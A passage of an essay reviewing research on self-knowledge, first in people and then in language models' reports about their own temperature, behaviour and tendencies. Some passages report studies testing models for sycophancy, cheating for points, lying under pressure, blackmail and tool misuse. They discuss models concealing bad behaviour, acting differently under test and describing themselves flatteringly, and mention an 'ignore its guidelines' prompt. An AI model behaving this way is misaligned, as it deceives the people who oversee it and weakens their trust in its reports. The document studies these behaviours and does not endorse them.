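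Participants in these studies predicted both their own behaviour and other people's, and they predicted other people's more accurately. They seem to have had a fairly realistic idea of how people behave but to have thought that it did not apply to them. Epley and Dunning's last two studies support this explanation, because participants readily used information about how other people had behaved to predict the behaviour of others but were reluctant to use it to predict their own.

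People can also overestimate how strongly they would react to somebody else's bad behaviour. In *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues, 2009), volunteers who were not Black waited in a room with a Black man and a white man, who both worked for the researchers. The Black man bumped the white man's knee on his way out, and in some groups the white man then made a racist remark about him. Other volunteers only read about the scene or watched a recording, and predicted how they would react. They expected to be very upset, and about 17% thought they would choose the white man as a partner for the next task. Those in the room reported little distress, and about 63% chose him.

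### Biased forecasts and forecasts that cannot tell people apart

These experiments compare average forecasts with average behaviour. People's forecasts of their own behaviour can be badly wrong on average even if each person knows something that an observer doesn't. Suppose Ruth, Tomas and two colleagues each receive $10, and a charity asks them how much they will donate. An observer who knows only that people in their position give $3 on average predicts $3 for each of them.

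| | Own forecast | Observer's forecast | Actual donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $9 | $3 | $6 |
| Tomas | $7 | $3 | $4 |
| Nadia | $5 | $3 | $2 |
| Karl | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| Average | $6 | $3 | $3 |

All four colleagues overestimate their donations by $3, so their forecasts are biased, but they rank the donations correctly. The observer's forecasts have no overall bias, because the errors of −$3, −$1, +$1 and +$3 cancel out, but they don't distinguish Ruth from Karl.

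The observer is more accurate by a common measure, the average squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors (how much they differ from one another). This is 3² + 0 = 9 for the colleagues and 0² + 5 = 5 for the observer. If the charity wants to know how much money it will receive, it should use the observer's forecasts, which add up to the correct total of $12, while the colleagues' add up to $24. But if it has time to approach only two people, it should use the colleagues' forecasts. Once the charity learns that people overestimate by $3, it can subtract this from each colleague's forecast and get every donation right, whereas no such adjustment would improve the observer's forecasts.

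The rows could also represent four occasions when someone asks Ruth for a donation. Her forecasts would then be too high every time, but they would still be higher on the occasions when she gives more.

Real people show a weaker version of this pattern. In *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning again found that people overestimated how likely they were to behave well, while their forecasts about others were much less biased. But people's forecasts about themselves better distinguished those who would behave well from those who wouldn't. Carlson (2023) found something similar in people's reports of their own motives, including how much they cared about others. The reports were biased, but they matched the preferences revealed by people's choices better than observers' guesses did, and they changed when the researchers shifted those preferences.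 The daffodil result therefore shows that we should lower people's estimates of their own generosity, not that people lack self-knowledge. Those estimates might still help us tell who is likely to be generous.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Researchers who study affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, have also mostly looked for bias. They have often found that people overestimate how much events will affect them, as in the study of students assigned to dormitories.

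Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that part of this error comes from how researchers ask the questions. Suppose a voter says she will feel terrible a month from now if her candidate loses. She may mean terrible about the election. A month after the defeat, a researcher asks how she feels in general, without mentioning the election, and she says she feels fine. Both answers could be accurate, because she was answering different questions.

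Levine and colleagues asked people to predict and later report their feelings in general and their feelings about a particular event, which was an election in one study and an exam grade in another. People accurately predicted how intense their feelings about the event would be. They overestimated only when they predicted their feelings in general and later reported them without reference to the event. Most people had misread the general question as asking how they would feel when thinking about the event, and a clearer question reduced the error.

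Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had overlooked substantial evidence that people overestimate their emotional reactions. Levine and colleagues' criticism still seems important for studies like the one on dormitories, because students asked to predict their overall happiness may have predicted how they would feel about where they lived. It is less relevant to the experiment on racism, since misunderstanding a question about feelings can't easily explain why people were wrong about which partner they would choose.

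Other people may have better information than we do about how much we will enjoy something. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) had women predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. The women made better predictions when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had seen his profile and photograph, even though the other woman knew nothing about their tastes.

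### What friends know better

Strangers can predict a person's behavior better than the person does if the person ignores how people usually behave. Friends have the added advantage of knowing the person. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) compared 165 people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by their friends and by strangers who had met them briefly in a group. She then checked the ratings against how each person behaved or performed in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. For traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, all three were about equally accurate.

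Vazire had predicted this pattern from how easily others can observe a trait and how much people want to have it. Anxiety is hard to see from outside, so anxious people have an advantage in judging their own. Intelligence is so desirable that people find it hard to judge their own impartially. Talkativeness is obvious both to talkative people and to those around them. But averaging ratings from several friends cancels out some of their individual mistakes, so a group of friends can judge a person more accurately than that person does, even if no single friend would.

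*Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) used recordings to measure what people did outside the laboratory over four days. Close friends and family predicted people's everyday behaviour about as accurately as the people themselves did. Each side often knew something the other didn't, so combining their reports would have been better than choosing between them.

Vazire's two features also explain much of the evidence about choices and forecasts. How much weight someone gives to kitchens over traffic is hard to observe, and few people care which answer makes them look better, so their own reports beat those of observers who have seen every choice. People very much want to find generosity and opposition to racism in themselves, and they overestimate both. The stockings are an exception, because shoppers missed the influence of position even though it was hidden from observers and unflattering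 to nobody. To have an advantage over an observer, a person must also have noticed what they are reporting on. Self-reports are therefore most likely to beat observers' reports on current feelings and intentions, on anxiety and similar traits, and on which considerations mattered in a recent, deliberate choice. To judge how intelligent someone is, or how well they will behave when that requires a sacrifice, it is usually better to ask a friend or look at what most people do.

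## The argument that a language model can mistake whose state it reports

Ruth could read an unsigned paragraph, notice its hesitant tone, and conclude that she was nervous when she wrote it. If Tomas wrote it, she may be right that the writer was nervous but wrong about who the writer was. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that language models are in Ruth's position when they report on themselves, because they rely on text, and text doesn't show whose state produced it. Her main example is an experiment in which a model guessed one of its own settings.

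### Guessing one's own temperature

The setting was the temperature, *T*. Raising it makes the text more random. The network gives each possible next token a score, *z*, and the program that picks tokens makes each token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If one token scores two points higher than another, the program picks it about 55 times as often at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as often at 1.5. The program applies the temperature after the network has calculated the scores, so the network has no direct access to it.

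In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 about its temperature setting in late 2024. When they only asked it to estimate the setting, it usually denied having one, and it sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and use the sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. In one example, at a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote, "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents." It described the imagery as unconventional and answered "HIGH".

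Comșa and Shanahan asked whether a correct answer of this kind would count as introspection. They think it would, on a deliberately modest account that requires only that the report accurately describe an internal state or mechanism and that a causal process link the two. In this case, the temperature affects the sentence, the model reasons about the sentence, and this reasoning leads to the answer. They did not measure how often the model was right, but they note that it was sometimes wrong.

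Even this modest account rules out some reports. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a poem about elephants and, in describing its creative process, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan think it was probably imitating what human writers say.

François Kammerer and Keith Frankish proposed a similar account in 2023. In their view, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. It need not represent them as mental states, and it may have to infer them. Researchers can apply accounts like these to animals and machines without first settling whether they are conscious. These accounts also fit the view, which Nisbett and Wilson's work supports, that people understand themselves partly by applying the theories they use to understand others.

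### Zakharova's argument

Zakharova thinks these accounts leave out what makes introspection a way of knowing about oneself. She starts from Shoemaker's remark that a person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Drawing on Evans, she explains this by the kind of information the person has. Information is self-specifying if it can't show that something is happening without also showing that it is happening to oneself. On Evans's view, feeling that one's legs are crossed provides such information. Zakharova's argument then goes as follows:

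1. Introspection uses self-specifying information, so it leaves no room for a mistake about whose state one is reporting.
2. A model that reports its temperature relies on text it has written.
3. The same text would support the same judgment about another system. A user or another model could read it and reach the same conclusion, and the model could judge someone else's text in the same way.
4. The text therefore leaves open the question, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?"
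5. The report is therefore open to misidentification, so it is not introspective.

Zakharova writes in one version of *Missing the Subject* that this question "plainly does arise", and in another only that it "plainly could arise". The weaker claim is enough, because a report is immune only if the mistake is impossible. For example, a developer could insert the sentence about quivering scents as prefill into the response of a model running at a low temperature. If the model then answered "HIGH", it would be right that a system with a high temperature had written the sentence, but wrong that it was itself that system.

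Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this problem, noting that any model could receive another model's conversation history and carry on as if it had taken part. To reduce this risk, they asked the model for the sentence and the judgment in a single response, which they regard as the work of a single entity. This doesn't answer Zakharova's argument, because a developer can also prefill the first half of a response.

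Zakharova adds that temperature reports aren't introspective even on the modest account, because the model is only drawing conclusions from its past behaviour. She compares it to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, finds it incoherent, and infers that she must have been anxious. This is a good objection to Kammerer and Frankish, who deny that a scientist is introspecting when she applies a theory to her own behaviour or brain scans. It is less effective against Comșa and Shanahan, who explicitly allow this kind of inference. Zakharova's better objection to them is that their account is too broad. A heating system can monitor its own thermostats and send the readings to someone's phone, but it would be odd to call this introspection.

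In the same paper, Zakharova separately objects that a language model has no lasting subject to do the introspecting. She follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that each step in a conversation is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre. Only the written record connects the steps. Even Derek Parfit, who was sceptical about the self, thought that a person's survival required connections with the right kind of cause, such as memories and lasting desires. Zakharova doubts that a transcript can provide these connections.

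If there is no subject, the model cannot mistake one subject for another. Zakharova therefore offers the argument about misidentification to readers who reject this objection, perhaps because they think a subject could exist for a single run of the network. But we can ask whose temperature a report describes without settling what a subject is. Two copies of a model can answer two users at the same time with different temperatures, and one copy's report can give the other's setting.

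### Comparing a model with other readers

Zakharova suggested testing whether models judge their own text better than text from other models. Song and colleagues had published a similar comparison two months earlier, in August 2025. In that experiment, four GPT and Gemini models tended to call their temperature high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Each model wrote three sentences for every combination of topic, prompt type and temperature, with 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567.

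The topic mattered less than the kind of sentence, but three of the four models answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

Song and colleagues then took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of judging them:

| Comparison | Who judged the temperature |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The model that wrote the sentence, in the same response |
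| Within-model prediction | The same model, shown the sentence as the work of an unnamed language model |
| Across-model prediction | A different model, shown the same thing |

The models judging a sentence from outside were also told what kind of sentence the prompt had asked for. Half of the temperatures were low and half were high, so guessing would be right about half the time. Neither self-reflection nor prediction did better than chance, and models were no more accurate when judging their own sentences.

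This last comparison matters because a model has a clue to its own temperature that other readers lack. At a high temperature, the program more often picks tokens that the network scored low. A model rereading its own sentence could in principle detect this, whereas another model would have to rely on its own, different scores. If the models had used this clue well, they should have done better on their own sentences, even without information about which model had written them.

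This tie at chance, like the ties near zero in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, is only weak evidence about how the models reached their answers. The effect of the word "crazy" is stronger evidence. It shows that the models relied on the style of the sentence or the wording of the request, which anyone could see, and so supports Zakharova's claim that their reports rested on public information.

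However, the models' actual mistakes mostly differed from the one she describes. Suppose a model running at a temperature of 0.2 writes a crazy sentence because the user asked for one, and then answers "HIGH". This is a mispredication rather than a misidentification, because there was no high-temperature system for the model to confuse with itself. Temperature reports are open to misidentification, as Zakharova argues, but in this experiment the models could not even tell a high temperature from a low one.

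### How models learn to say "I"

Šekrst proposes two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet to be evidence for what it reports. Under the reference condition, "I" must refer to the system producing the statement. Under the causation condition, the reported state must help cause the statement. The causation condition can be tested by asking whether the statement would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt had stayed the same. For example, a recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather, even if the statement was true when it was recorded. The temperature reports in Song and colleagues' experiment do badly on this test, because changing the model's sampling temperature made little difference to its answers.

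A failure of reference differs from misidentification. When Šekrst asked the finished version of a small model, OLMo 2, to write a diary entry as itself, the model described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with birdsong and walks by a river. The "I" in the diary works like the "I" of a character in a novel. The model has not mistaken somebody else's walk for its own, since there was no walk.

To trace such statements through training, Šekrst ran a fixed set of tests on OLMo 2 and Pythia at 66 points during their initial training. In this phase, a network learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Šekrst also tested OLMo 2 after the later stages that turned it into an assistant, and counted how often certain phrases appeared in the training text. The results for "as an AI language model" were:

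| Training text | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia's initial training text | 0 |
| Text similar to OLMo 2's initial training text | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues for OLMo 2 | 2,664 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers for OLMo 2 | 4,907 |

The smaller Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, generated a description of itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all of these accidental. OLMo 2 did not pick up the standard denials during its initial training, though Šekrst had expected it to because the text included conversations with chatbots. After four trillion tokens, the model gave "feelings" a probability of only 0.0013 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Training on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues raised this probability to about 0.25.

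Before OLMo 2 saw those dialogues, it could already write as an AI, but 74% of the time it did so when continuing a story about a chatbot. Šekrst concludes that the model first learned to depict machines that talk about themselves, and only later to answer as one.

The finished model's answers still depended heavily on the prompt. When asked "Are you conscious?", it denied being conscious in 23 of 25 attempts, but when Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. In another test, Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, and the share of continuations in which the model referred to itself as an AI fell from 34% to 5%.

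Šekrst explains why a model's trained denials of consciousness are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. In the last stages of training, developers adjust a model towards the answers that annotators prefer, but the annotators can't see the model's internal states. If a denial were false, this process wouldn't detect the mistake, and the model would learn to give the denial just as often. The same applies to affirmations when annotators prefer those.

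One might object that people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. Šekrst replies that we have independent evidence that people's reports depend on their states. For example, the reports change with the strength of a stimulus. Šekrst claims only that these tests don't show that models' reports depend on their states, and leaves open the possibility that they sometimes do.

The models in this study were small, but *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) examined trained denial in 115 models. It draws a different lesson, citing evidence that models have measurable access to their own states and asking whether training distorts their reports. If it does, denials are a reason to change the training rather than to stop asking models about themselves. But on this view too, a denial that comes from training is not good evidence that the model has nothing to report.

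### Which reports the argument covers

Zakharova draws a conclusion about language models in general, but the second step of her argument applies only to reports that rest on text. Temperature is an especially favourable example for her because the network has no direct access to it. Other reports might rest on internal activity that does not appear in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* presents evidence that models can, to some extent, distinguish their earlier internal states from text they have read, and *Me, Myself, and π* reports that leading models predict their own behaviour better than similar models predict it. If any reports do rest on such internal activity, her argument does not show that they are open to misidentification.

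We can test whether a model has access to its own internal activity by making the text useless as a guide to that activity. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had models repeat the same sentence for fifty turns. After each turn, they received a score based on their internal activity, such as how strongly it represented the sentence as positive. The researchers told the models to maximise the score but didn't tell them what it measured. The experiment used two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

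In the tests of positivity, the activity drifted in the same direction even when the scores were random. Some effects of the real scores were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and types of sentence. The models therefore showed no reliable control over their internal activity. A model might still be able to report a state it can't control, so this result does not show that all of its reports rest on text.

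Information can also be private without being self-specifying. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and users may not see it. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could estimate its temperature during this hidden reasoning. A user could not check the evidence, but it would still be text, and a developer could have written some of it, so the question "is it me?" would remain open.

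A report based directly on internal activity would be safer from misidentification, because that activity normally comes from the model's own processing. People's memories are similarly protected, as long as nobody transplants parts of brains. The protection is weaker for models, because researchers can already alter their internal activity. This raises the question of whether an altered state belongs to the model, just as a pain that begins in somebody else's brain raises the question of whose pain it is.

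The first step of Zakharova's argument is also open to question, at least as a test of whether a system can introspect at all. People sometimes learn about themselves from public evidence too, as the speakers in Lind and colleagues' experiment seem to have done when they listened to find out what they had said. We conclude only that those reports did not rest on introspection alone, not that the speakers never introspect. The same should go for models, since the temperature experiment shows that a model can produce a report about itself by reading text but leaves open whether it can also do so by other means.

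If a model's report rests on text, we should trust it about as much as another equally capable reader's judgment of the same text. That could still justify a lot of trust, since some texts reveal a great deal about how their author produced them. A record of who wrote each passage would also let us rule out misidentification, but it would not have helped the models Song and colleagues tested, which did no better than chance even on sentences they had just written.

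## Experiments on whether language models predict themselves better than observers can

In the temperature experiment, models judged their own sentences no better than other models did. They might be better at predicting their own behaviour, because a model has the network that will produce the behaviour and an outsider doesn't. To test this, researchers ask a model what it would do in some situation, put it in that situation, and compare its predictions with those other models make about it.

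### One model predicting another

Much of this work builds on an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models, for instance, what the second letter of their answer would be when asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If a model would output "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". Other questions were whether a number it gave would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model could predict the whole answer just by answering. They didn't let the models write out any reasoning before predicting.

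The models were bad at predicting their own behaviour at first. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model further (fine-tuned it) on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4% on sets of questions it had not seen during this training.

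The examples might have taught GPT-4o about its habits in the way they would teach anyone. The researchers therefore gave a second model the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new questions:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

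GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Neither a lack of ability nor a lack of examples can explain this, since GPT-4o was the more capable model and its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of forecasts. This changed GPT-4o's answers to many questions. On those questions, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If it had just memorised a description of itself in the first round of training, its forecasts should have kept matching the old answers.

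### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answers. When a model is asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". A model with a different network might continue the phrase with a different mountain.

This would also explain where the models failed. Even after training, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they forecast how long a response would be, whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, or what they would call the main character in a story. A model runs its network many times to write a story, and it can't do all that computation in the single run in which it makes its forecast.

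The advantage also disappeared for some short answers. Llama 3.1 learned to predict whether it would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. A model can therefore become quite good at predicting itself without knowing anything that an observer couldn't learn. The same caution applies to more recent work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their response. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of test absent from their training, but the researchers are careful not to call this introspection.

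Singh and colleagues consider whether simulating one's answer is a form of introspection. They accept that it uses privileged access, but deny that it requires a model to represent its own states. Someone asked what she would say if asked for the capital of France can just think "Paris", without examining any of her beliefs. The forecast also has little practical value when anyone could put the question to the model and see. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses direct questioning as a remedy. Models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation, so the researchers let them send the altered question to themselves through their own API and read the result.

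### Why similarity is a confound

A language model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it will tend to predict itself better than a dissimilar observer can, even if its predictions draw on nothing private. Similarly, suppose Ruth, a lawyer, predicts the wording of her next contract better than a journalist does. She may have some inner view of how she writes, but perhaps any lawyer with her training would have predicted it just as well. To find out, we would have to compare her with a colleague who writes almost exactly as she does.

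Song, Mahowald and Hu designed a test around this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters and gave them no extra training. Some were nearly identical versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started.

With open models, researchers can compute the probability that a model gives to any sentence. For a grammatical sentence *S*₁ and a slightly different ungrammatical one *S*₂, the model's direct preference is log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂). The researchers also asked each model about the sentences in words, for example which was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. If a model's replies are based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match its twin's.

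Once the researchers allowed for similarity between models, the models had no advantage in reporting on themselves. The analysis covered 294 pairs of sentences, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed. The models judged grammar fairly well, whether measured by their replies or by their probabilities, but the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities was never above .25. It was no higher than the correlation with a very similar model's probabilities. The researchers found the same lack of advantage when models chose which of two words better continued a text. Some of those texts were nonsense or random strings of words, so there was no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

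If the models had been simulating their own preferences, their replies should have matched their probabilities closely. They seem instead to have answered from separate, explicit knowledge of grammar, which is roughly what Song and colleagues conclude. But these models had no special training, and Binder and colleagues' models needed training before they had much success.

The objection about similarity still applies to Binder and colleagues' main comparison, because none of their observers was a near-twin. Their experiment with Claude's answers partly answers it, since the old and new versions of GPT-4o were closely related and the forecasts matched the new one better. Simulation would itself make similar models better at predicting each other, because a model that works out its own answer has also worked out what a near-twin would probably say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large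 Language Models* similarly attributes the advantage to a model's access to the abstractions it has learned, and does not treat these findings as evidence that models are aware of their own processing.

More recent studies have mostly found an advantage, but have not removed this difficulty. In *Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026), models without special training, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, predicted their own words and choices better on average than other models predicted them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help an outsider predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Neither study included a near-twin of the model in its comparison. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to describe a network's internal workings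 described their own best, but also that they described other networks better the more similar those networks were to them.

### Describing oneself or describing AI assistants

We usually want to know how a model tends to behave, rather than the second letter of its next answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six companies on their knowledge of their own tendencies. They ran the tests between June and August 2026, and tested the three most advanced models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with and without reasoning.

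The models took nine tests of behaviour, including discrimination, cheating for points, lying under pressure and blackmail. Each test covered a range of situations. In the test of sycophancy, for example, a model answered multiple-choice questions in various academic subjects, and a user then insisted that a different option was right. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject and asked it to predict these rates. Its score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, so a model scored high if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave way more often. A model that made the same prediction for every subject scored zero.

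They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The average scores were:

| What the model saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 |
| The actual test questions | .24 | .28 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at .35, though this comparison somewhat favours the average because averaging cancels out individual mistakes. When each model's predictions were scored separately instead, they correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with the other models' behaviour.

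The models' descriptions of themselves were nevertheless very stable. When the researchers split repeated answers to the same questions into two halves, the correlation between the halves was between .8 and .95. Some of this stability came from models denying a behavior in every case. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way to a user on any subject, and every model predicted that it would not misuse tools under pressure in any of the situations tested.

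Blandfort and Pawar tried to rule out other explanations for the low scores. Random variation in the models' behaviour would limit even a perfect predictor, so they estimated this limit and dropped cases in which the behaviour was too erratic or too constant to be a useful test. The scores could also have been low because the models behaved alike, which would leave each model with nothing distinctive to know about itself. The models were nearly alike on the test of academic knowledge, where they all did worst on the same subjects, but they differed greatly in when they broke an airline's rules while working as its booking agent.

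The models may have misunderstood what the researchers were asking. Showing them the actual questions removes this doubt for the short tests, but in the longer tests the models saw only the start of each task. The researchers also considered that models might know about their bad behaviour and hide it. They tried a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones, and found no sign of this. Slang and reassurance made one model more willing to admit misusing tools, but not the others.

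The model might also have still been simulating itself when asked about AI agents in general, because the description of the situation addressed it as "you". When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person, it made no difference whom the question was about. They also gave six models records of their own and one another's behavior in some situations, and asked them to predict behavior in the remaining ones. The models used their own records no better than one another's.

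The researchers couldn't rule out that a model recognised a test and behaved unusually well in it, and they couldn't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The advanced models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models', but the uncertainty was large enough to hide a modest improvement.

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. When the models saw only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. People also overestimate their own generosity, but their forecasts still help to tell generous people from others, whereas the models' forecasts hardly helped to tell the models apart.

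Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models. Qwen3-30B's accuracy in predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 34% to 70%, but its score for describing its general tendencies rose only from .13 to .20. They suggest that a model's response to a prompt is already present in the network's activity when it reads that prompt, so training only has to connect that activity to the forecast. No single run represents how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations. This hypothesis fits the earlier failures with long outputs and would explain why success on one kind of self-prediction is such a poor guide to success on the other.

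### Decision weights instilled by training

An earlier experiment found that models could report some of their tendencies fairly well. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters. For example, Macbeth always chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for every feature, and the character chose the option with the higher weighted total. They never showed the models these weights.

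When the models made new choices for these characters, the weights inferred from their choices correlated .84 and .87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each feature. These reports correlated .54 (GPT-4o) and .50 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights that guided their choices. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75.

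The models couldn't have relied on common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the original versions of the models did barely better than chance. They also couldn't have looked back at their choices, which they had made in other conversations. But they may not have been observing a decision either. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which it could recall without weighing anything up. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open. People have such knowledge too, as when someone remembers that she prefers window seats.

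The questions were about Macbeth, so this stored knowledge might not be about the model. Both models had learned from the same 5,000 choices, so GPT-4o's reports would presumably fit GPT-4o-mini's choices too. The experiment included no comparison with an observer that could show whether either model knew something about itself that the other didn't.

The training in accurate reporting also improved the models' reports about characters whose preferences they had never been taught, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned to recite the instilled weights. However, common sense could explain some of the accuracy for these characters. A model may draw on the same general idea of Jean Valjean when it chooses a cereal for him and when it says what he looks for in one. Asking a different model what he looks for would show how much of the accuracy comes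 from that general idea.

Retraining experiments can't easily show whether a model's report draws on a current process or on stored knowledge, because retraining may change both. A better test would alter the network's activity during a decision without changing what it had learned. If the report changed to match, it could not have come from stored knowledge alone.

### What the player knows and what a teammate knows

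Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether a model can tell that it has missed something, which is a simpler kind of self-knowledge. He had 28 models play a text game in which characters put objects into containers, move them, and go in and out of a room. The game then announces who must name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns a point. Before anyone answers, the model can pass, or it can give up half a point to ask another player what is in the container or to tell them.

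When the model had to answer and had left the room while others stayed behind, it should have asked its teammate, because the others might have moved something. When the teammate had to answer, the model should have told them about any change they had missed. Guessing would be right half the time in both tasks. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at the first task, but the most recent ones did as well as people at the second. A group of the more capable models averaged 53% on the first task and 89% on the second.

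These models could play the game, since they averaged 92% on the first task when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of who knew what. When he asked six models the question directly, without the game, they judged their teammate's knowledge correctly 95% of the time and their own 61.5%. The problem largely went away when models reasoned in writing, and several recent models that did so matched the human players.

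The test does not measure privileged access, because the story contains everything a player needs. The two tasks also differ in a way unrelated to the self. The story describes the change that the teammate misses but can't describe one that the player misses, so the player has to allow for an event the story doesn't mention. The ten people who played found this no harder, but it may be harder for a model. A better comparison would include a teammate who might have missed something the story left out.

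Ackerman noticed that models tended to do better when their written reasoning called the player "I" rather than "you". This might mean that some models didn't apply the same rules to themselves as to everyone else. But models that used "I" very often sometimes just kept repeating that they knew the answer.

### Whom a wrong prediction describes

A model that wrongly thinks it knows what is in the box credits itself with knowledge it lacks. This is mispredication, because the model has not confused itself with its teammate. Most wrong forecasts are errors of this kind. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes the information that shapes what a system does from the information available when it assesses itself. A model may give way more often on questions about law than on questions about chemistry, and be unable to report this because the pattern affects its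 answers but not its descriptions of itself. This failure can be explained without supposing that the model confused itself with another system.

A model can give a false generic self-description because it wrongly assumes that it is typical of its group. Suppose it reasons that AI assistants rarely give way to users, that it is an AI assistant, and that it therefore rarely gives way. If it in fact gives way often, its conclusion is false of itself but true of most other assistants. The error may look like a misidentification because the description fits other models about as well as the one that gave it, but the model is right that it is an AI assistant, and that premise doesn't identify it with any other assistant.

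The same assumption can work in the other direction. When six of Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted one another's results in academic subjects, their predictions fitted the predicting model's own results (.28) better than the other model's (.21). The models seem to have worked through the questions themselves and given their own results as the other model's. Ruth would do much the same if someone asked how Tomas would phrase a clause and she imagined writing it herself. She would be treating herself as a good guide to Tomas without thinking she was him.

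A self-description describes someone else when it rests on information about another system that the speaker mistakes for itself. If a developer showed a model another model's record, labelled as its own, and it concluded, "I give way 40% of the time," it would be correctly describing the other model but mistaking that model for itself. Fine-tuning can produce a less clear case. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changes its behaviour, so its later self-description is partly about the model it used to be. Whether that description is merely out of date or about a different system depends on whether the earlier version counts as the same system.

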